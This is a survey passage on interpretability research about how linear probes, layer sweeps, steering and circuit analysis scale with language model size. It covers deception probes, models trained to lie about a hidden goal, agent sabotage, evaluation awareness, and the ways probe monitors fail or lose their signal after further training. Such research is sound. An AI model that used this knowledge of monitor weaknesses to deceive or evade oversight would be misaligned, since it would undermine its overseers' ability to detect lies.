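Deployed models have had chat and safety training, but Wu and Wei fitted their laws on models without it. They partly checked whether the laws hold for chat models by testing the linear probe on truth judgement in all seven Qwen2.5 chat models. The error fell with size at a similar rate (α was 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the base models with the same number of labels). But the error was lower than in the base models at every size, and predictions using the base models' constants were too high in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average. A team would therefore have to refit the law on small chat models before using it on a large one.

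The size of a mixture-of-experts model can be counted as all its parameters or only those it uses for each token. One Qwen3.5 model uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, and its probe error was 0.044. The family's curve of probe error against model size gives 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion. The model's error therefore matches that of a dense model of intermediate size, and it is closer to the curve's value for the total parameter count.

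Probe error also depends on training length. In Olmo 3 7B, the linear probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released base model. That drop is larger than the difference between the released 7B and 32B models, since the 32B model's error is 0.072. A scaling law based only on model size can therefore mislead when the small and large models were trained very differently. The data also end at 72 billion parameters, so they do not show whether the curve continues to a trillion.

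It is less clear why the error falls. Larger models know more facts, which may explain part of the fall, since a probe cannot recover a fact that the model never learned. Knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the error falls faster on the sycophancy dataset than in truth judgement, and the sycophancy dataset uses only facts that a 0.5B chat model had judged correctly. Larger models also have wider residual streams, which may help by giving the probe more numbers to work with. The probes are scored on separate test examples, so memorising the training examples cannot explain the lower error. Width could still have a real benefit, and across the families it predicts the error about as well as the parameter count does.

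A more basic limitation is that the labels describe the texts the model reads rather than its own behavior. The sycophantic replies come from templates, not from the model, and every example in the jailbreak and prompt injection datasets ends with the same refusal. The probes therefore show how well a model's activations distinguish true from false text, or harmful from harmless text. Researchers may not be able to detect the model's own lies equally well.

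### Deception probes in Gemma 3

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied responses that the chat versions of Gemma 3 at 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B generated themselves. In the main dataset, the models answered factual questions under a system prompt asking for either an honest or a deliberately false answer. Two other datasets covered deception in role-play and answers that contradict the model's own apparent beliefs. Kumar trained a linear probe at every layer, using activations from the last token of each response.

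The best probe for the main dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size. Probing was already almost perfect on the smallest model, which left little room for improvement with scale. Wu and Wei found a similar problem in public datasets.

Kumar added style instructions, such as to answer like a pirate, a robot or Shakespeare, and reused the same probes without retraining. The average AUROC across eight styles was 0.652 at 1B, 0.759 at 4B, 0.609 at 12B and 0.485 at 27B, so the 27B probe was no better than guessing. Kumar attributes this to the probes having learned small differences in style between honest and deceptive answers, which larger models remove by following style instructions more faithfully.

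Kumar then trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on data that included four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. The average AUROC on the unfamiliar styles was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. The paper concludes that scale appeared to harm the probes only because their original training data was narrow.

The figures support only part of that conclusion, because the second experiment also used layer 34 of the 27B model instead of layer 27. On the four test styles, the probe trained without added styles scored 0.485 at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. Varied training data then raised the score to 0.983, so most of the recovery happened before the training data changed. The corresponding 4B probe also did better in the second experiment, rising from 0.78 to 0.92, so the experiments may have differed in more than layer and training data.

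Either way, the apparent harm of scale is an artefact. In the second experiment, the 4B and 27B probes without added styles were about equally robust, at 0.916 and 0.921. The first experiment alone would have suggested that deception becomes harder to read in larger models, when the main problem may have been one poorly chosen layer. Layers 27 and 34 would have looked almost equally good on the original data, because nearly every layer scored above 0.99.

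Kumar also claims to have ruled out the idea that a single direction represents deception, because a probe restricted to the activations' first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80. This does not follow, because the first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, which may have little to do with deception. An ordinary linear probe also scores activations along one direction, and those probes scored 0.998 or more. A more convincing test examined whether the probes were detecting uncertainty about the next word. Removing everything related to that uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

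### The lie or the instruction to lie

In the main Gemma 3 dataset, every deceptive response follows an instruction to deceive. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instruction, whether or not the model obeyed it.

The models often failed to lie when instructed to. Depending on model size, 29% to 41% of the responses labelled deceptive still contained the correct answer. Kumar scored these failed lies and the successful ones separately. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 for successful lies and 0.998 for failed ones at 27B, and 0.998 and 0.999 at 4B. If the probe were detecting false statements, it should have done much worse on the failed lies.

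A crude check sorted the responses by searching for the exact text of the reference answer. One response correctly said that the musical *South Pacific* is set in World War II, but the check counted it as a successful lie because the reference answer was "WWII". A few such errors could not explain near-perfect scores in both groups, however. Kumar accepts that the probe identifies the prompt rather than the outcome, but notes that it might still be detecting an intention to deceive. The dataset provides no way to distinguish that intention from the instruction that produced it.

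This ambiguity goes back to the design that made deception probes look promising. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) introduced probes trained on pairs of instructions. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply to an honest system prompt and to a dishonest one, and the probe learns to tell which prompt preceded it. The method leaves out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe cannot just judge whether the finished statement is true. Kumar says the original study reported an AUROC of 0.999 on Llama 3.3 70B. This result is an early demonstration that such probes can work on a fairly large model.

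More recent work gives better evidence that probes can detect something beyond the prompt. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which they define as statements the model believes to be false. Their dataset has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. In most of them, the conversation itself reveals the falsehood, for example because the assistant misreports something it said earlier.

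They then tested the probes on cases where the transcript doesn't reveal whether the model is lying. They had two models deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one model had the goal, so its denials were lies, but both models' transcripts had the same structure. A probe distinguished the two kinds of denial with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. No instruction in the text could have produced that result. The two models were trained differently, which might leave other traces in their activations, but the probe was not trained on either model's denials.

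Hollinsworth and colleagues also applied their probes to much larger models than Kumar did, including a Qwen3.5 mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters. They report that the probes detected sabotage by AI agents better as the underlying model grew. The probes' training data are still largely artificial, and only 5.5% of the conversations contain the step-by-step reasoning that current frontier models produce.

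### Other kinds of lie

A probe trained on one kind of deception often fails on another. Kumar trained a probe on each of the three Gemma 3 datasets and tested it on the other two, for six transfers at each model size. The table's first two result columns show how well probes trained on the other two datasets performed on answers that contradict the model's beliefs. The last column averages all six transfers.

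| Gemma 3 model | Probe from role-play | Probe from instructed lies | Average of six transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.797 | 0.217 | 0.53 |
| 4B | 0.854 | 0.215 | 0.55 |
| 12B | 0.433 | 0.753 | 0.58 |
| 27B | 0.222 | 0.147 | 0.42 |

The role-play probe goes from useful at 4B to strongly misleading at 27B. Kumar takes such results to mean that larger models represent different kinds of deception more separately. But the evidence for a trend is mostly one bad result at 27B. The other probe improved sharply between 4B and 12B before collapsing, and the average rose slightly up to 12B.

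Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that suited the target dataset and found no overall improvement at 12B or 27B, which would rule out a poor choice of layer as the cause of the failures. However, that analysis gives starting averages of 0.711 and 0.602 for transfers that average 0.58 and 0.42 in the main results. This discrepancy is unexplained, so the layer remains a possible cause, especially given the results of the style experiments.

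Transfer also fails in other models of similar size. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on general examples of lying and tested them on four specific kinds of lie in Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a separate probe on each kind.

| Kind of lie | General probe | Probe trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 1.00 |
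| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Giving wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.94 |

The two columns differ in more than the lies used for training, because the specialised probes read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. Even so, the specialised probes show that the activations contained the information that the general probe got backwards.

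This failure persisted in larger models. Moustafa and colleagues note that the benchmark's creators found an AUROC of 0.12 for false denials of hazardous knowledge in Llama 3.3 70B. Moustafa and colleagues found a milder failure in Gemma 2 27B, where a general probe scored 0.35, so the result depends on more than parameter count.

Moustafa and colleagues also compared training on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. No single type of lie gave the best probe on every test, and mixing all three never gave the best result. This seems to conflict with the success of the much broader dataset that Hollinsworth and colleagues built. But Moustafa and colleagues used only 1,000 examples, and three types may be too few to train a probe to detect what lies have in common.

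### Scores below chance

A probe with an AUROC of 0.14 still separates the two classes, but it ranks them in reverse, so flipping the sign of its scores would give 0.86. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can produce a result like this, even though it can look as if the model has hidden or reversed its knowledge of the truth.

In Jayabahu's experiment, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a researcher who trains a probe only on those conversations cannot tell which of the two it has learned. With a rival, they are always opposite, so a probe that has learned the expected answer will rank every case backwards when the researcher uses it as a truth detector. On rival conversations, the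 probe's AUROCs for the truth and the expected answer must add up to 1, so 0.006 for the truth means 0.994 for the expected answer.

The figure of 0.006 comes from a Gemma 2 9B model that learned through rewards to lie to every rival. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. It had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of including rivals. The result does show that a linear probe could still read the true bit from the activations. The task is also unusually simple because the prompt states the bit outright, so a probe may just be finding a stored copy.

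A second experiment makes comparisons between model sizes harder to trust. Jayabahu gave 14 versions of the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B and trained a new probe on the ally conversations for each version. These probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival conversations. A single probe, trained on a separate version and then left unchanged, scored at least 0.875 on all 14. On the version where the new probe scored 0.080, the unchanged probe scored 0.986, although both scored perfectly on the ally conversations. This suggests that the low score came from how the new probe was trained rather than from the wording reversing the model's representation of the truth.

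Researchers who compare models of different widths have to train a new probe for each model, so they cannot run this check directly. The Gemma 3 role-play probe's fall from 0.854 at 4B to 0.222 at 27B could therefore reflect a change in how the model represents deception, or only a change in which of several equally good boundaries the training found. Jayabahu does not claim to have explained other researchers' failures. One precaution is to train probes at every size on both honest and deceptive cases, including some where the truth differs from the expected answer.

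### Readable information and information the model uses

Even a probe that measures the right thing shows only that the information is readable, not that the model uses it.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and both are 1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false. The rest of the model uses only the second coordinate. A probe on the first has an AUROC of 1, but setting that coordinate to zero does not change the model's answer.

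A better probe score therefore does not guarantee better control. Singh and Chaudhary's evaluation-awareness vector separated prompts better in Gemma 3 4B than in the 1B model, but steering with it worked no better. Wu and Wei's law likewise describes only how well probes read states, so it is no reason to expect steering or ablation to improve at the same rate, or at all.

A monitor can rely on a signal that doesn't cause the behaviour, as long as the two continue to occur together. But if the model doesn't use the signal to produce the behaviour, further training can change either one without the other. Jayabahu cites a study of four models in which reinforcement learning reduced probes' average AUROC outside their training domain to 0.376, although the training never penalised the models for what the probes detected. A developer who trains a probe before the last stage of post-training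 would have to retest it afterwards, however large the model is.

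## Layer-by-layer measurements: where in the network the signal lies

Choosing a layer in a large model at the same relative depth as the best layer in a small one would avoid most of the search, but the results from Arditi and colleagues give little reason to expect this to work. The depth of the refusal directions they found showed no consistent trend with model size. In studies of evaluation awareness, the best layer's relative depth shifts even more between models.

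### How a layer sweep works

Most of these studies copy a method from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions such as whether it knew it was undergoing an evaluation, each with two lettered answers, and appended one letter or the other. At each of the 80 layers, they computed the difference in means between the two kinds of answer, v. To score a new prompt, they projected every token's activation onto v and took the mean:

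s(x) = (1/T) Σ h_t · v

where T is the number of tokens. The test prompts came from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which includes 400 prompts labelled as either evaluation or real use. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of AUROC against depth, and researchers usually report the height and position of its peak.

Nguyen and colleagues built directions from six sets of training prompts. The two best reached an AUROC of 0.829 at layer 24 and 0.816 at layer 23. On the same test, prompt length alone scored 0.584 and a count of special characters scored 0.598, so the probes detected more than these simple cues. But the worst set peaked at layer 71, with an AUROC of 0.642. Changing the training prompts therefore moved the peak from 29% to 89% of the way through a single model.

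### The disputed power law

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size as a power law, which would let developers forecast it in models they haven't yet built.

Their evidence is a scatter plot with a smoothed trend line. They report 15 models but name only ten in the four families they kept, and only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes. They excluded Qwen2.5 because other researchers had reported that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. But Qwen2.5's probes didn't improve with size, so excluding it makes the trend look more general than it is.

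Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, restored Qwen2.5 to the analysis and tested more model sizes within each family. The last column of the table shows how accurately the models answered when Manek asked them directly whether each prompt came from an evaluation or from deployment. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

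| Model | Peak AUROC | Relative depth of peak | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |
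| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.515 |

No power law fits these figures. The probe's score rises and falls in Qwen2.5 and falls steadily in Gemma 2, and the best score comes from a 1B model. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so the gap between Qwen2.5 14B and 32B could easily be due to chance. The falls in Gemma 2 and between Qwen2.5 3B and 7B are too large to attribute to chance.

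Manek also checked whether Qwen2.5 had memorised the test. He gave each model the first 60% of a question and compared its continuation with the real one. The overlap was low for all 11 models and no higher for Qwen2.5 than for the others. These questions were also harder for the models to predict than similar ones from the same dataset. The results don't rule out looser familiarity with writing about AI testing, but they give no good reason to exclude Qwen2.5.

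The two studies' results conflict less than their titles suggest, because they mostly tested different model families. Singh and Chaudhary's vectors also separated test prompts better in larger models within the Gemma 3 (up to 12B) and Phi-3 families. Evaluation awareness, as measured by this kind of probe, increases with size in some families and decreases in others, so a trend in one family is a poor guide to another developer's frontier model.

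### A peak before any attention

Manek also claims that the signal peaks in the last layers of small models but in the first layers of large ones. He suggests that small models need most of their layers to separate the two kinds of prompt, while larger models may represent the distinction early, as a property of the whole prompt. If so, making test questions more complicated would do little to disguise them.

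This explanation is hard to reconcile with the result for Qwen2.5 14B. The model has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is layer 1. Manek read each layer's activations before its attention step, so the layer 1 activations are only each token's starting vector, with no information from other tokens. At that point the model cannot represent any property of the whole prompt.

The score is then just a weighted word count. If e(x_t) is the starting vector of token t, the formula becomes

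s(x) = (1/T) Σ e(x_t) · v

and each word contributes the same amount wherever it appears. The direction v is stranger still. It comes from activations at the answer letters, and before attention these depend only on whether the letter is A or B. Apart from its sign and length, v is therefore the difference between the model's vectors for "A" and "B", which has nothing to do with testing. If such a direction reaches an AUROC of 0.754, the two halves of the test set must differ in their vocabulary.

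This reading depends on converting Manek's relative depths into layer numbers. The conversion works for the Qwen2.5 models except the 28-layer 7B, whose relative depth of 0.560 doesn't match a whole layer. At 32B, the peak is at layer 2, after one round of attention, when the model can have combined only a little context. Chaudhary and colleagues also found a peak at layer 2 in Qwen2.5 32B and at layer 3 in Gemma 3 27B. These results show that the early peaks are reproducible, but because the test prompts were the same, they don't show that the probes detect recognition. An early peak also doesn't show that later layers lack a real signal, since a word count may score slightly higher on this test.

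The early shift in Gemma 2 27B is also doubtful because even the best probe is weak. Its AUROC of 0.586 is below the 0.598 that Nguyen and colleagues got on the same test by counting special characters. If all 46 layers were useless and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 0.56 by chance, so which layer scores highest is weak evidence about the model.

### Wording or recognition

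In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested whether probes respond to a prompt's format or to its purpose. Test questions usually have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, while real requests are conversational. Devbunova collected prompts with all four combinations of format and purpose, partly by having a language model rewrite real requests as benchmark questions. She trained one probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the standard way, to distinguish benchmark questions from conversational requests, and another on all four combinations. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

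| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, conversational | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real request, conversational | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real request, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to react to the template rather than the style of the language, since rewriting real requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect. The error rate on the rewritten requests was between 94.3% and 94.6% at every layer Devbunova reports, from the 8th to the last, so a layer sweep would not have revealed that the probe was measuring format.

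The second probe may have learned to recognise the four sources of its training data, since Devbunova tested it on new examples from those same sources. That would explain its success more simply than her conclusion that it learned the real distinction. The conversational "tests" were opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark, and it is hard to see how a model could tell that a single line of dialogue belongs to a test. Neither probe classified any prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as an evaluation.

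Manek's probe was trained on questions about being evaluated, not on benchmark layouts, so Devbunova's result doesn't refute his. But it does mean an AUROC of 0.75 on a single test set is not enough, at any layer, to establish that a model recognizes it is being evaluated.

### Several abilities under one name

Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean different things. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared six measures across 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The measures included how well a model identifies transcripts of tests when asked, how well a probe separates test prompts from other prompts, and how much a model's compliance with harmful requests changes depending on whether the prompt describes the situation as real, hypothetical or graded.

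Only one of the 15 correlations between these measures was statistically significant. Models better at identifying test transcripts were less easily swayed by the framing of a harmful request (rank correlation ρ = −0.79), and this held after the researchers controlled for model size. The correlation between identifying transcripts and probe performance was only −0.11. However, with 32 to 36 models per comparison, a true correlation of 0.3 would often have gone undetected, so some of the measures may be moderately related.

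Larger models were modestly better at identifying test transcripts, with AUROC rising by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. The best model, Qwen3 14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's four combinations, no model exceeded 0.622 and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, so sensitivity to format accounted for much of the apparent ability.

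Nayan and colleagues argue that the models' internal representation is more robust than their answers. They trained a probe on SAD prompts and tested it on reworded versions of prompts it had not seen. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even where rewording reduced a model's own accuracy from 0.575 to 0.338. This rules out exact wording as the explanation, but the rewording kept each prompt's meaning, so the probe could have relied on differences in subject matter between the two halves of the dataset.

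### No common depth

Estimates of the best layer vary widely even when researchers study the same concept.

| Measurement | Models | Best relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction (Arditi and colleagues) | 13 models, 1.8B to 72B | 0.26 to 0.78 |
| Deception probe (Kumar) | Gemma 3 27B | Nearly every layer above 0.99 AUROC |
| Evaluation probe (Nguyen and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.29 to 0.89, depending on training prompts |
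| Evaluation probe (Manek) | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 32B | 0.02 to 0.97 |
| Evaluation probe (Nayan and colleagues) | 35 models | Median 0.46 |

The median peak across the 35 models is at 0.46 of the network's depth, but any given model may peak elsewhere, so the median alone doesn't justify aiming for the middle of a particular network.

Part of the spread comes from picking the best of many layers. Suppose every layer of a 48-layer model has a true AUROC of 0.75, and measurement errors are independent with a standard error of 0.024. The best measured layer would score about 0.80, and it could be any of the 48. Measurement error alone would put the peaks of two such models a third of the network apart on average. In practice, layers are tested on the same prompts and share much of their content, so the best score is less inflated. The peak's location is still unstable when the curve is flat or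 has two humps. For example, if a model scores 0.750 at layer 2 and 0.754 at layer 46, its peak is at 96% of its depth, but raising the first score by 0.005 would move the peak to 4%.

Reporting every layer that scores about as well as the best one would avoid this, although for Kumar's deception probe that would be nearly all of them.

Where the signal appears also depends on which tokens the probe reads. Heidari and colleagues tested probes on six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, reading only the last token of each prompt. All six reached an AUROC above 0.7 at their best layer. In Nemotron 49B, a model derived from Llama, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance after that. When the researchers averaged over all tokens, the middle layers also separated the two kinds of prompt, but in reverse, with an AUROC of about 0.3. Manek looked for the layer with the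 highest AUROC, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues looked for the one furthest from 0.5 in either direction. On a model like Nemotron, those two rules could select different layers from the same curve.

### How larger models use their extra layers

Matching layers across models by relative depth is more plausible for a network's general organisation. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether deeper models perform new kinds of computation or spread the same computation over more layers. They fitted linear maps from every layer of a shallow Qwen model to every layer of a deeper one and measured how well each map predicted the deeper model's activations. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads a similar computation over more layers.

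They also found that the process has two main phases. In Llama 3.1 70B, each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream shrinks sharply near the middle of the network. Skipping a layer in the second half has little effect on how the model processes later tokens, but it still affects the prediction of the next one. The second half seems mainly to refine that prediction. Most of these measurements used only ten mathematics problems.

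Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the same transition in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 32B. They measured the cosine between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to. The cosine is negative when a layer mostly erases what is in the stream and positive when it strengthens it. Depending on the task, the change from erasing to strengthening came 61% to 75% of the way through the 1.5B chat model and 69% to 73% of the way through the 32B one. There is no sign of a large shift with size, though Hu and colleagues warn that their measures of depth are somewhat unstable.

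Manek's peak moves from the end of the network to the beginning in this same model family, so a general reorganisation of larger models cannot explain the move. Either the representation of evaluation changes place while the rest of the processing doesn't, or the probe detects different things in small and large models. The second explanation is more likely, because the probe in the 14B model is probably detecting word count.

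Although the overall pattern is stable, a particular safety concept may sit at a different relative depth in different models. A linear map can predict most of the variation in a model's activations and still miss a concept that accounts for very little of it. That would fit the mixed results of moving steering vectors between models. Matching layers by relative depth worked for a direction that reduces rechecking in Qwen3 but almost completely failed for refusal in Llama.

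### Predicting where steering will work

Even a correctly located probe peak may be the wrong place to steer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa trained a probe that classified concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, yet steering at the early layers did nothing. He proposes choosing the layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. For a set of N questions with one-word answers, his measure is

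A(ℓ) = (number of questions whose top-ranked word at layer ℓ is correct) / N

A high value means the concept is already in a form that the output step can turn into words. A steering vector added there can change the answer directly, whereas a probe can succeed with information that the output step doesn't use.

In the four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters that Billa compared, A was zero for the first 70% to 80% of the network and then rose quickly. Steering followed the same pattern. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a vector for "Paris" at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while adding the same kind of vector at layer 13, the middle of the network, had no effect. For four of the five question types, steering at the layer with the highest A had at least 99.7% of the effect it had at the best layer. For geography, A was highest at layer 25, where steering had only 0.1% of the effect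 it had at layer 22.

Some of this success comes from depth alone, because both A and the effect of steering increase towards the output. Their rank correlation across all five question types was 0.78. A separate calculation that held layer number constant gave an ordinary correlation of 0.51, still clearly above zero.

The late layers that suit one-word facts may not suit safety behaviour. Billa found that the refusal direction in Llama 3.2 1B was already effective in the middle of the network. Refusal shapes a whole answer, and Csordás and colleagues' results suggest that late layers have little influence on later tokens, so an early or middle layer may be a better place to change it. Some behaviours may also need edits at several layers. Nayan and colleagues found that steering evaluation awareness at one layer barely changed how well three models identified tests. Steering three layers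 of Llama 3.1 8B together affected three different tasks, while random vectors did not. The single-layer and three-layer results came from different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the benefit of using more layers.

Training can also change which layer is best. When Heidari and colleagues steered Olmo 3, the layers that responded most were scattered in the base models. Fine-tuning on example answers concentrated the response in fewer layers, which stayed the same through later training. A layer chosen on a base model may therefore be wrong for the chat model of the same size.

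Billa's measure partly transfers between models. Concepts with high peak values of A in Qwen2.5 1.5B also tended to be steerable in Llama 3.1 8B (ρ = 0.85). This predicts which concepts a researcher can steer, but not at which layer. To find the layer, Billa recommends computing A on the target model itself. This requires only one run per prompt and takes about a thirtieth of the compute needed to try every layer of a 32-layer model. For behaviours that a single word can reveal, there is therefore little reason to reuse the layer found in a smaller model. Nobody has yet shown that the method works above 8 billion parameters or for longer answers.

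## Case studies: features and circuits examined in large models

A layer sweep can show where a signal is readable but not what the model computes there. To find that out, researchers work out what the components of a single model do. Such a study can show that a mechanism exists in that model but not how it changes with size, and it rarely covers everything that contributes to a behaviour.

### A stable algorithm with changing parts

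Circuit analysis began on very small models. A well-known analysis from 2022 explains how the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used this task and three others to test whether such circuits persist in larger models or after more training. They extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. For larger models, up to 12 billion parameters, they tracked only behaviour.

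The target circuit is the smallest part of the network that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when everything outside it receives activations from a corrupted prompt. In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so "John" would be the right answer. If the model still assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John", the circuit contains most of what the task requires.

In Pythia 160M the circuit works in three steps:

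- Induction heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
- A second group, the S-inhibition heads, uses this information to turn the next group's attention away from "John".
- Name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

Tigges and colleagues measured each group's importance by dividing the effect of ablating it by the effect of ablating every component that could feed the same step. The name-mover and copy-suppression heads scored above 70% and the other groups generally above 50%, in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These scores stayed stable for the rest of training once the circuit had formed.

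The individual heads that carried out the algorithm changed during training. In Pythia 160M, one head in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head (which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday") faded in layer 5 just as another grew stronger in layer 11. A developer who had built a monitor on either head would have lost the signal, although the description of the algorithm remained correct. Trott's 1-back heads also had a consistent function but an inconsistent position.

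The evidence for a shared algorithm is less complete than the paper's title suggests. A score slightly above 50% means that other components account for almost half of a step's effect, and the larger models also used duplicate-token heads, which are not part of the 160M circuit. Circuit size also correlated with model size, at 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks simple enough for small models and caution that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms. Their models had no safety training, so the models could not have contained a refusal circuit.

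### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

A year earlier, a Google DeepMind team had taken the opposite approach and started from a behaviour that its smaller models lacked. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When the models had to give the letter of the correct answer, the 1B and 7B versions scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing, and the 70B version scored 68%. The 7B model reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead, so it had some of the knowledge but could not match it to a letter. The study covers only this matching step, not how the model recalls the facts.

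Because the residual stream is a sum, each component's direct contribution to the final scores can be computed separately:

c = W f / s

where f is the component's output, W is the part of the output matrix for the letters A to D, and s is the scale of the final residual stream. The researchers then subtracted the average over the four letters. If a head adds 3 to A, 1 to B, 1 to C and −1 to D, the average is 1, so its net effect on A is 2.

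Of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the positive net effect on the correct letter. Replacing these 45 components' activations with those from another question made the model favour that question's correct letter, with most of its usual accuracy. The existing methods therefore worked on a model about 600 times the size of the GPT-2 example.

A head in layer 24 first moves information about the correct answer's text to the last token of the prompt. The correct-letter heads then attend from that token to the matching label and copy its letter to the output. The strongest of these heads is in layer 40.

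Working out what these heads represent was harder than finding them. An attention head compares a query vector at one token with a key vector at each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys into three dimensions without harming the heads' performance. This alone is little evidence of what the heads represent, because any four points fit into three dimensions once their average is subtracted. The researchers guessed that the three dimensions encoded an item's position in a list, and tested this by changing the prompts.

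New separators made no significant difference, but when random capital letters replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the penalty for giving the correct letter a low probability). With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did the task badly and the heads seemed not to contribute at all. The heads apparently respond partly to position and partly to the particular letters, so the description "the Nth item" does not predict their behaviour on unfamiliar input, which is the kind that matters most to someone relying on a circuit to keep a model safe.

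The account has other gaps. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects under intervention, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation. Later components may compensate, as in self-repair. The study also treats each MLP as one unit, so it does not show what individual neurons do.

Chinchilla 7B cannot do the task, so researchers could not have found this circuit in it. But Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the ability appears only at 70B because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard to learn. If so, a small model trained on more of these questions might have the circuit, and the gap between the two models would be due to training data as much as to size.

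### Tracing refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

More recent work replaces whole MLPs with features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight production model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder uses features to reproduce what an MLP does to its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of all later layers.

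Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a replacement model, with error terms added to make up the difference between it and Haiku. For a given prompt, the researchers trace which features activate which others on the way to a chosen output token, remove the weak connections, and group features with related meanings. They call the result an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers test this hypothesis by suppressing or boosting the features in Haiku itself.

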